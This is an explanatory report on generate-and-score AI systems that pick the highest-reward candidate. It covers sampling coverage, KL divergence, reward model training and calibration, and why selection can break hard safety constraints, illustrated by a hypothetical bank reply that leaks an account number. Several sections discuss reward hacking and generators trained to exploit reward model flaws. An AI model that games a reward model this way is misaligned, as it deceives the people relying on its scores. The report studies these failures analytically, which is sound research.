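# Generate-and-score AI systems: how picking the highest-reward candidate works and fails under hard safety constraints

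## How a generator and a reward model produce one output

A generate-and-score AI system drafts several answers to one request and releases only one. The generator, usually a large language model, writes the answers. A second model, the reward model, scores each answer for quality, and the system releases the one with the highest score. Researchers and AI companies use this design to get better results from an existing generator, mostly in mathematics and programming. The simplest version is called best-of-N, where N is the number of answers drafted.

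The design can fail when answers must also meet an absolute condition, such as never disclosing private data, because the selection rule compares only reward scores.

### One run, step by step

A prompt $x$ comes in. The generator draws N outputs, $y_1$ to $y_N$, from the same probability distribution. They differ because the generator picks each next word partly at random. Together they make up the candidate pool. The reward model, which has usually learned from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, then takes the prompt together with each candidate and computes a score, $\hat r(x, y_i)$. The selection step is one line:

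$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \hat r(x, y_i)$$

The "argmax" is the candidate with the highest score, not the score itself. The user sees only $y^*$, not the other N − 1 candidates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the procedure as a Monte Carlo search, meaning a search by random draws, for an output with a high reward. A larger N makes the pool more likely to contain a strong answer but requires more computation, since the system must generate and score N candidates for every prompt.

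The selection rule depends only on the order of the scores. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, and the top candidate wins whether it leads by 0.001 or by half a point. In the standard model of human comparisons, as Liu and colleagues point out, the data determine only the differences between scores, so a score of 0.90 has no fixed meaning on its own. The rule also always returns a candidate, so it releases the highest-scoring one even if all N are bad.

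### A reply that must not contain an account number

In a hypothetical case, a bank customer asks why a transfer failed. The bank's one absolute rule for automated replies is that they must not reveal an account number. The generator samples four candidate replies.

| Candidate | What the reply does | Score | Reveals the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Apologises and lists common reasons for failed transfers | 0.62 | No |
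| B | Explains this failure and how to try again | 0.71 | No |
| C | Explains this failure in full and quotes the account number | 0.90 | Yes |
| D | Refuses to discuss the transfer | 0.40 | No |

C has the highest score, 0.90, so the system sends it, as designed. People tend to like specific answers, so a reward model trained on their comparisons will tend to score specific answers highly, and C is the most specific of the four replies.

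The numbers in the table are proxy reward, a stand-in for true reward. True reward is the quality the bank and the designers want, and the system cannot observe it when selecting an output. Liu and colleagues write true reward as $u(x,y)$ and measure the damage as the best achievable true reward minus the true reward of the highest-scoring output, $\max_y u(x,y) - u(x,y^*)$. High average accuracy does not guarantee that this gap is small. A reward model could score thousands of ordinary replies almost correctly and the customer would still get C, because scoring errors affect the customer only when they determine which reply is selected.

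The ban on account numbers is a hard safety constraint, a condition that every released output must meet whatever its other merits. True reward comes in degrees and allows tradeoffs, so a curt reply can make up for its tone by being accurate, but no amount of helpfulness makes up for disclosing an account number. The bank wants the reply with the highest true reward among those that meet the constraint, whereas best-of-N picks the reply with the highest proxy reward in the whole pool. Training the reward model to penalize disclosures would narrow this gap but not close it. In this pool, the penalty would have to exceed 0.19 for B to outrank C, which discloses the number. Enforcing the constraint requires another mechanism, such as a check that removes violating candidates before the ranking.

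The order of the draws also matters. If the generator had stopped after A, B and D, the system would have sent B, which is a good reply. With one more draw, the output's proxy reward rose from 0.71 to 0.90, but the output broke the rule.

Reward hacking, in which proxy reward rises while true reward stalls or falls, can happen without any intent by the generator. The generator's samples vary at random, some happen to have features that the reward model scores too highly, and the argmax selects those samples.

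### Selecting with a reward model and training on one

Developers also use reward models for something else, and it is easy to run the two uses together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer changes the generator itself, adjusting its internal weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, averaged over prompts:

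$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator before training, KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. After training, the developer no longer needs the reward model, and the generator responds differently to every prompt.

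Best-of-N doesn't change the generator's weights, so a given prompt always draws from the same distribution, and only the choice among the draws depends on the score. In the survey's terms, the reward model works as a reranker, not a training objective. This makes selection easy to adopt and undo. An operator can swap the reward model or change N in an afternoon, even with a commercial generator whose weights are inaccessible. Selection requires extra compute for every prompt, while training requires a lot of compute once. Selection is also limited to the candidates the generator has just produced, a limit training doesn't have.

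According to the survey, best-of-N combines readily with generators already trained with RLHF. But both methods optimize the reward model's score, which is only a proxy, so both inherit its mistakes. Liu and colleagues warn that a flawed reward model can make best-of-N worse than it looks, and that a larger N may add to the risk by making it easier to find an output that scores well because of the flaw.

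### From summaries to mathematics

The survey credits best-of-N to Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation and to Nakano and colleagues' 2021 paper on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser. Both projects are also cited as early examples of training on a learned reward, a use that developed alongside best-of-N.

Cobbe and colleagues applied the design to mathematics in 2021. Their scorer, which they called a verifier, estimated whether a solution was correct, a narrower question than whether people would like it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) traces today's score-based verifiers to that work and two successors, by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023.

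The early OpenAI experiment isolates what the scorer contributes, because the generator never changed. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one generator from GPT-4, without reinforcement learning, and drew 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. Different scorers then chose from the solutions, and a program graded each choice by its final answer. A scorer trained only on whether final answers were right did slightly better than a majority vote, which takes the most common answer and needs no reward model. A scorer trained on human labels for every step of a solution picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and its lead over the other methods widened as N, the number of solutions to choose from, grew.

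The researchers repeated the comparison on recent examination questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 samples per question. The step-by-step scorer got 72.9% right, the final-answer scorer 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. Both scorers used the same generator, so the nine-point gap between them comes only from which candidate they returned. Lightman and colleagues write that the system is "only as reliable as the reward model itself". Mathematics is a favorable test in one respect, because a program could check the chosen answers afterwards and give the experimenters the true reward of every selection, whereas a bank that sends out customer-service replies has no answer key.

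Later work has changed the scoring more than the basic loop. A typical scorer grades each candidate separately. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim and Jang (2026) describe a scorer that uses the whole pool to estimate whether each candidate is correct. They report accuracy gains of up to 6% over strong baselines when picking one solution out of 64.

### Where the design is in use

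The most explicit account from a leading AI company is in the appendix to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025). It describes testing on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that the model must fix by writing a code patch. For its "high compute" results, Anthropic sampled several patches in parallel and discarded any that broke the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work. An internal scoring model then selected the best of the rest. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. In September 2025, Anthropic reported using the same three steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose from 77.2% to 82.0%.

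The regression tests in the middle step run the code instead of using a learned score. They come before the ranking, so a patch that fails them is rejected however highly the scoring model would have rated it. The bank would need a similar check for account numbers. Anthropic published only the combined effect of sampling, testing and scoring, and did not give the number of attempts, so how much the tests contributed is unknown.

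Interconnects' newsletter article *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* reports that Anthropic also applied parallel sampling and its scoring model to benchmarks of command-line work, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The article calls the presentation arguably misleading because the reported scores came from a version of the model that users could not access. The complaint is fair, and the figures are evidence only that Anthropic used best-of-N selection in its benchmark runs, not in the product. A similar footnote accompanied Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model tied the strongest human result on an engineering exam and beat it only when it made parallel attempts and the best one was kept.

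Companies now sell products that use parallel sampling, but they don't always disclose whether a reward model is involved. The GPT-5.5 system card (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning extra computation run in parallel while the model answers. This term covers best-of-N, majority voting and other ways of combining several attempts, so it does not establish that a learned score picks the answer. OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately in certain cases because the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards required.

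Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini, differs further from plain best-of-N, which always returns one of its original candidates unchanged. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (August 2025), the system generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers, so the final output may not match any of the original candidates.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes parallel repeated sampling as the most common way to spend extra computation on answers. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) calls choice from a finite pool the "dominant inference-time deployment pattern", which it says includes agents that choose among possible actions. These claims are judgements about the field, not counts of deployed systems, and repeated sampling includes majority voting, which uses no reward model. The company documents provide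 stronger evidence, though it is narrower in scope.

Much of the current research concerns agents, systems that carry out a task through a long series of commands. Each candidate is then a complete run, which can be hard to grade. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, prompt an existing language model to grade runs on a 20-level scale instead of using a specially trained reward model. Such a grader ordinarily reports only its most likely grade. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, this produced ties in 27% of comparisons, and an argmax can't choose between tied runs. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. They then compare runs in pairs and return the one with the best average result.

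The method solved 86.5% of the tasks in the benchmark's second version, even though its scorer is far from perfect. In the researchers' own tests, their best configuration ranked a successful run above a failed one about 78% of the time. When *Agent-as-a-Verifier* applied the method to 180 runs from tasks with both successful and failed attempts, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Some of that clustering may come from the formula, which keeps every pairwise result between about 0.27 and 0.73, but the rule still has to pick a winner from nearly equal scores.

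Kwok and colleagues calculate that a selector that always recognised a successful run would have reached 98.9% if it could choose from the pooled runs of every system on the benchmark's leaderboard. This ceiling is generous because no single generator produced all those runs, but it means the pool contained a working solution for nearly every task.

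## What the generator contributes to the candidate pool

A better selector would have helped on Terminal-Bench, but no selector can return a good answer that the generator never sampled. If none of the bank's candidate replies had explained the failed transfer, the customer would have received a useless one even with a perfect reward model.

### The chance of at least one good candidate

Suppose each draw for a given prompt is good with probability $p$, independently of the others. One draw fails with probability $1-p$ and all N fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the pool contains at least one good candidate with probability

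$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 64$, the chance that every draw fails is about 4%, so a generator that is wrong nineteen times out of twenty still has a 96% chance of supplying at least one good candidate. Going from 32 draws to 64 raises that chance from 81% to 96%, but going on to 128 adds less than four points. The same formula works for any property, including unwanted ones. It also gives the chance that at least one reply in the pool quotes an account number, which is one reason unsafe selections can become more common as $N$ grows.

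Pass@k, also written pass@N, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. It equals the accuracy of a system that always selects a correct candidate when there is one, so it is an upper limit on the accuracy of a system that selects with a learned reward model. Researchers usually estimate it from a larger batch of samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the standard method: draw $n = 256$ outputs, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of $k$ outputs that include at least one correct output, $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

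The formula is easy to misuse because $p$ is the success rate for a single prompt, not an average over prompts. Suppose a generator succeeds on 10% of draws for half the prompts and never for the rest, so its average success rate is 5%. With 64 draws per prompt, it will almost certainly produce a good candidate for each prompt in the first half and none for the rest. It therefore succeeds on about 50% of prompts, but the formula with $p$ = 5% gives 96%. The correct calculation applies the formula to each prompt and then averages the results, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using the average $p$ always overestimates success when prompts differ in difficulty.

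The error can be large. Bay and Yearick analysed a released dataset in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. With that average, the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one correct answer after 15 draws, but only 88% of the problems had a correct answer among all 256.

Prompt difficulty also affects how quickly failures decline as the number of samples, N, grows. If success rates across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of prompts with no good candidate eventually falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means the generator rarely succeeds on many prompts. Halving that share then requires $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many samples, which is four times as many at $\alpha = 0.5$ and sixteen times as many at $\alpha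 = 0.25$.

### Temperature and repeated answers

The value of $p$ depends on how the operator samples from the generator. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) gives the usual definition. If the model assigns token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, then sampling at temperature $T$ uses

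$$p^{(T)}(v) \propto p(v)^{1/T}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99% and 1%. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the generator always picks the most likely token and writes the same answer every time, so drawing 64 candidates is no better than drawing one. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) makes the same point about AdaDec, a decoding method whose final choice of token is deterministic, so repeated runs add nothing. At very high temperatures, every token becomes about equally likely and the output becomes nonsense.

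The best temperature lies in between and is sometimes surprisingly high. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tried 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. With 100 samples per problem, the estimated chance of at least one passing program (pass@100) peaked at 91% at a temperature of 2.6, then fell. But the passing programs were still fairly alike in structure. A version of the model fine-tuned for variety produced more varied programs than the original did at any temperature. Its pass@100 was also five points higher, but the confidence intervals overlap, so that gain may be noise.

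Mixing temperatures may help more than raising them. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) sampled four Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and found that the models solved different hard problems at different temperatures. Across five benchmarks, the share of problems solved was 7.3 percentage points higher with the mixed pool than with 1,024 samples at the default temperature. The mixed pool also had about twelve times as many samples, so this comparison overstates the benefit of mixing.

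A fairer test used AIME 2025, a competition exam with 30 questions. For one of the models, increasing the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at a single temperature solved no more problems, while mixing temperatures solved two more. The larger batch produced some new correct answers, but Wu and colleagues discarded them because their reasoning failed a GPT-5 validity check.

I would not read too much into which temperature suits which problem, since the successes are so rare.

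For one question, 2 of 1,024 solutions were correct at a temperature of 0.7 and none were correct at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both settings, a batch of that size would contain no correct solutions about 13% of the time.

Higher temperatures also make selection harder. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found that the best temperature rose with pool size when the selector had the answer key. When a learned reward model chose instead, lower temperatures were generally better, and at high temperatures accuracy fell as the pool grew. The extra randomness produced more bad candidates, and the reward model sometimes picked them.

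Even at a sensible temperature, a pool contains many repeats. In the Llama data, 256 answers amounted to a median of about 13 distinct ones, after weighting by how often each appeared. The at-least-one formula still holds for a single prompt, because $p$ already reflects the generator's tendency to repeat answers. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions and found almost no dependence between draws beyond the difficulty of the problem. But repeats mean that a reward model given 256 candidates is effectively choosing among a dozen or so answers, and if those are all wrong, further draws will mostly repeat them.

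### Coverage

Papers on repeated sampling often use "coverage" as another name for pass@N. In the theory of selection it has a related but broader meaning: how much probability the generator gives to the outputs one would want selected. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it with a coefficient. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the generator and $\pi^*$ the desired policy, meaning the distribution of outputs one would like the system to produce. The coefficient is the expected ratio of their probabilities, taken under the desired policy:

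$$C^{\pi^*}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A low coefficient means good coverage. The coefficient is 1, its minimum, when the generator already matches the desired policy, and infinite when the desired policy uses an output that the generator never produces.

To apply this definition to the earlier example, suppose the desired policy is the generator restricted to its good outputs, which together have probability $p$. Every ratio is then $1/p$, so the coefficient is 20 when $p = 0.05$. About three times that many draws, 60, give a 95% chance of at least one good candidate. A more demanding target has a much higher coefficient. If the bank wanted one exact reply that the generator wrote once in a million attempts, the coefficient would be a million.

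Coverage matters even with unlimited computing power, because the reward model makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues show that no selection method can guarantee a loss below a certain level, which rises with both the coverage coefficient and the reward model's error.

### How far selection moves the output distribution

While coverage compares the generator with a target, KL divergence here compares it with the system's output after selection. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before. It is zero if selection leaves these probabilities unchanged.

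For best-of-N there is a simple formula. Rank every possible output by its score and give each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, but the best of N draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which piles up near the top. The KL divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.84 nats for $N = 16$, 4.55 for $N = 256$ and 10.0 for $N = 60{,}000$, the largest pool in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because the value grows logarithmically with $N$, the distribution of selected candidates stays fairly close to the generator's even when the pool is very large.

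The formula does not include the quality of the reward model, so an excellent reward model and a useless one move the distribution equally far at the same N, provided neither gives tied scores. KL divergence therefore measures how strongly the system has selected, not whether the outputs got better. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, and warned against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

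For years researchers treated the formula for the KL divergence as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which doubles its probability, however many samples the system draws. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

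The formula overstates how far best-of-N moves from the generator when the generator repeats answers. It is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice in N draws, as with long, open-ended replies. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at around 20 samples. Older studies that relied on the formula therefore overestimated this distance, which made best-of-N look slightly worse than it was.

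### When earlier scores shape later candidates

These formulas all assume independent draws. Some systems instead use the reward model while candidates are still being generated, so they need different formulas.

Tree search is one example. In a simple version, blockwise best-of-N, the generator writes N short continuations, the reward model picks one, and the generator continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL bound grows in proportion to the number of blocks. With 16 continuations for each of ten blocks, the bound is 18.4 nats, compared with 1.84 for ordinary best-of-16. Ordinary best-of-N would need about 250 million complete answers to reach the same bound, while the blockwise version generates about as much text as 16 complete answers.

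This more efficient search requires the reward model to score unfinished answers, and one early mistake removes every good answer that would have followed from a rejected block. The at-least-one formula no longer applies, because all the surviving candidates share the same beginning. The KL result is purely theoretical and bounds how far the search can move the outputs, but not how often the search goes wrong.

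Revision guided by scores raises a similar problem. Here the generator sees its earlier drafts and their scores, then tries again. If $p_k$ is the chance that draft $k$ is good given that all the earlier ones failed, the chance of at least one good draft is

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{N}(1-p_k)$$

When feedback is useful, $p_k$ rises and revision beats independent sampling. But a generator can also keep revising a bad idea. If $p_k$ starts at 5% and halves with each revision, the total chance never reaches 10%, however many drafts the system generates. The scores can also steer drafts towards whatever the reward model overrates, so that the pool contains more overrated candidates than independent sampling would produce. Finding out how often this happens in practice requires experiments.

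### Generators trained for selection

Training a generator to raise its score can build in the same dependence, because samples that trigger a flaw in the reward model become more common. Liu and colleagues warn that a generator trained this way may exploit the reward model's weaknesses, which is why the usual training objective includes a KL penalty. Selecting candidates afterwards with the same reward model offers little protection, since it will overrate the same outputs.

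Chow and colleagues tested several kinds of training on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using a competition mathematics benchmark. Before training, 60.0% of the problems had a correct answer among the model's 32 candidates, but a learned reward model picked a correct answer for 26.8% of the problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward model's score did poorly. They say the likely cause is reward hacking, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

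A different method did better by rewarding the generator during training only when the answer the reward model chose from 32 candidates was correct. Accuracy with 32 candidates rose to 30.8%, and accuracy with a single sample rose from 22% to 26%. The share of candidate pools containing a correct answer barely changed. The most likely explanation is that the generator learned to avoid wrong answers that the reward model overrates. So a generator can learn to avoid a reward model's errors when it is trained on correctness, or to exploit them when it is trained on the reward model's score.

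Another version trained the generator to get at least one correct answer into the pool, without involving the learned reward model. That raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, but helped much less when the learned reward model selected the answer. The best result required using the same reward model in training and afterwards, so an operator who swaps it later would probably lose some of the benefit. The method also needs known correct answers during training.

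Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, train a generator for best-of-N without an answer key. They first convert each raw score to a percentile, the share of the original generator's outputs for the same prompt that score lower. They call this calibration, although a percentile is a rank, not the probability that the answer is good. They then reshape the percentiles to suit best-of-N and train on them with the usual KL penalty. On dialogue and summarisation data, this improved win rates by up to 3–8% over other training methods. A separate judge model decided the winners, which guards against crediting outputs that merely score well on the reward model, but its verdicts are still a proxy for true reward.

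Training can also make the pool less likely to contain a correct candidate. In Chow and colleagues' programming tests, standard reinforcement learning lowered the chance of a correct program among 16 samples from 61.6% to 59.8%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends reporting pass@256 alongside single-sample accuracy, since one can rise while the other falls. Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause this loss. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained with it stayed ahead of its original version on AIME 2025 as the number of samples grew, and the original caught up only when they mixed sampling temperatures.

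These experiments mostly involve small models and problems with checkable answers. Chow and colleagues' generators had 2 and 9 billion parameters. The experiments don't show what happens when the same reward model is used to train a much larger generator and then to pick from its samples, and nobody can check the answers.

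## How the reward model learns its scores and where they go wrong

When nobody can check the answers, a reward model usually has to learn from people's comparisons. Liu and colleagues note that picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

### Training on pairs

Developers typically build the reward model from a pretrained language model. They remove its last layer, which predicts the next token, and attach one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, the network turns the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of the list. Training adjusts the network until these sums fit the choices people made.

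The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects scores with choices. If $y_w$ is the answer a person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the predicted probability of that choice is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the logistic loss, which for each pair is

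$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to this gap has a size of one minus the predicted probability of the preference, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it.

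In the bank example, reply C, which quoted the account number, scored 0.19 higher than reply B. If those scores came from a Bradley-Terry model, the gap would predict that 55% of people prefer C to B, but best-of-N sends C every time.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If everyone always agreed, widening the gap would keep lowering the loss, and training would keep pushing the scores apart. Gaps stay finite because people sometimes choose the other answer. A trivial improvement that 95% of people prefer therefore produces a gap of about 3, while a serious fault that most people overlook may produce almost none.

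### Ranking and calibration

Since the loss depends only on the gaps between scores, many sets of scores fit the same comparisons equally well. The table shows the bank's four replies with their original scores, with 0.3 added to each score, and with each score doubled.

| Candidate | Original | Plus 0.3 | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists common reasons | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| B: explains this failure | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
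| C: quotes the account number | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| D: refuses to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Adding 0.3 to all four scores leaves every gap the same, so the training loss doesn't change and C still wins. But suppose the bank sends a reply automatically only if it scores above 0.65. Only B and C pass with the original scores, but all four pass after the shift, including the refusal. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't establish whether a 0.71 on one prompt is better or worse than a 0.71 on another.

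Doubling the scores also leaves C in first place but widens its lead over B to 0.38 and raises the predicted preference from 55% to 59%. At most one of these two predictions can be right. *RewardUQ (2026)* gives the usual definition of calibration: among all the pairs for which the model predicts a preference with probability $p$, people should have that preference a fraction $p$ of the time. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the predicted and actual frequencies.

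This error can be small. *WildReward (2026)*, which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations, reports an error of 2.76% on one benchmark after using half of the data to fit two numbers that convert score gaps into probabilities. That is a good result for comparing answers, but the method doesn't give the probability that a single answer is acceptable.

Ranking errors can harm any selection method because they can put the wrong candidate first. If scores are miscalibrated but in the right order, best-of-N still picks the right candidate. Miscalibration causes trouble when an operator relies on the score values themselves, for example to set a threshold or to send the day's hundred lowest-scoring replies to staff for review.

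Weighted sums are also vulnerable, but only to errors of scale. Suppose the bank adds a second learned score for privacy, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. B now wins, 1.01 to 0.90. If the original scores double, C wins, 1.80 to 1.72, even though neither model's ranking has changed. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores on a prompt would raise every total equally, so the winner would stay the same.

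*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models (2026)* concludes that safety gating (deciding whether to release or block an output) needs a calibration layer on top of the reward score. For the bank, that would mean collecting replies with and without account numbers and measuring how often replies in each score range disclose one. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that the calibration of reward models correlated "strongly but not perfectly" with their benchmark accuracy, so good ranking is only a partial substitute for calibration.

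### Where the errors come from

People are inconsistent, and each comparison records a single choice, so the labels are noisy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, simulated the effect of this noise. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained much smaller reward models on 300,000 comparisons labeled from its scores. In one version, the answer with the higher gold score always won. In the other, they drew the winner at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels.

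The small models still learned from the noisy labels. With and without noise, the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach kept rising with the number of comparisons, $M$, but slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. That term grows by only about 40% when $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000.

This kind of noise is easy to handle because it follows the formula that the reward model assumes, so it averages out over many comparisons. But annotators also make mistakes in common. If most of them miss an account number in a helpful reply, collecting more of their comparisons will make the reward model reproduce that oversight more precisely.

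Reward models also pick up surface features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback (2026)* explains how this can happen when training minimises the average error over the whole dataset. If preferred answers tend to be detailed or polite, the model may give more credit for detail and politeness even on prompts where they are irrelevant.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. The model then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions would show the effects of rewriting. Three people, four reward models and three commercial language models judged each pair.

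The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Their choice conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The preference for lists was the strongest, but reward models disagreed with people least on those pairs, about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this disagreement miscalibration, but in this report's terms it is a ranking error, so it affects best-of-N directly. Part of the 39.4% is probably ordinary disagreement among people, since a majority of three votes can easily go either way on a close pair.

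The training data explains some of the bias. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind all four reward models, when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Extra training on pairs in which the exaggerated version loses reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

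Reward models can also make errors when their input differs from their training data. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) collected 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had reward models score the same answers with and without the question. For a reward model based on Tulu-3 8B, removing the question cut rank accuracy, a measure of how reliably correct answers outscore wrong ones, from 74% to 58%. Without the question, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and fell by six percentage points by 256, whereas with the question it peaked at 64 and showed no clear decline afterwards.

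The missing question was only part of the problem, and the unfamiliar layout probably caused much of it. When Gui and colleagues masked the question but kept the usual chat layout, rank accuracy recovered to 70% and the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. A Skywork reward model's accuracy fell only from 81% to 80% when it was given the same answers without the questions. An operator would have had to run the test to learn which of the two models was fragile.

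Rare violations matter most for a hard safety constraint, but direct measurements of how reward models handle them seem to be lacking. Simple arithmetic suggests that training would do little to correct mistakes on them. Suppose one comparison in 100,000 includes a reply that discloses an account number, so a dataset of 300,000 comparisons contains three. If the reward model gets all three wrong by a gap of 2, they add only about 0.00002 to the average loss. The model is therefore likely to score these replies by other features they share with popular answers, such as being specific.

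The same scarcity limits testing. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 450 safety prompts, and the reward model with the best overall score got 96.7% of them right, making about 15 mistakes. Even a perfect score would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 150. The prompts also test whether the reward model favours refusing or complying in the right places, whereas a bank needs to know whether the reward model will mark down an otherwise excellent reply for one forbidden detail.

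### Whole answers, steps and written judgments

The reward models described so far are outcome reward models, which read a finished answer and output one number. A process reward model instead scores each step of a solution. The best-known early example is the scorer in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which beat a final-answer scorer on mathematics problems in 2023. It estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Multiplying penalises longer solutions, even when each of their steps is more likely to be correct. For example, twenty steps at 98% each give a score of 67%, while five steps at 95% each give 77%.

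Step scores can show where a solution went wrong, but they need a label for every step. Some researchers have replaced human labellers with language models, which cost less but add a new source of noise.

Generative reward models, which include ordinary language models prompted to act as judges, write an assessment before giving a verdict. In principle, this lets them work through a calculation first, whereas a model that outputs only a score tends to rely on superficial patterns.

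*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling (2025)* compared these designs across 14 domains. Among models that output a score directly, scoring whole answers worked as well as scoring steps. Models that wrote a judgment of the whole answer were the most reliable and improved results in every domain, while models that wrote a judgment of each step were not competitive. The paper attributes this to noise in the automatic step labels, which makes long solutions hard to assess, especially when the generator makes a mistake and later corrects it.

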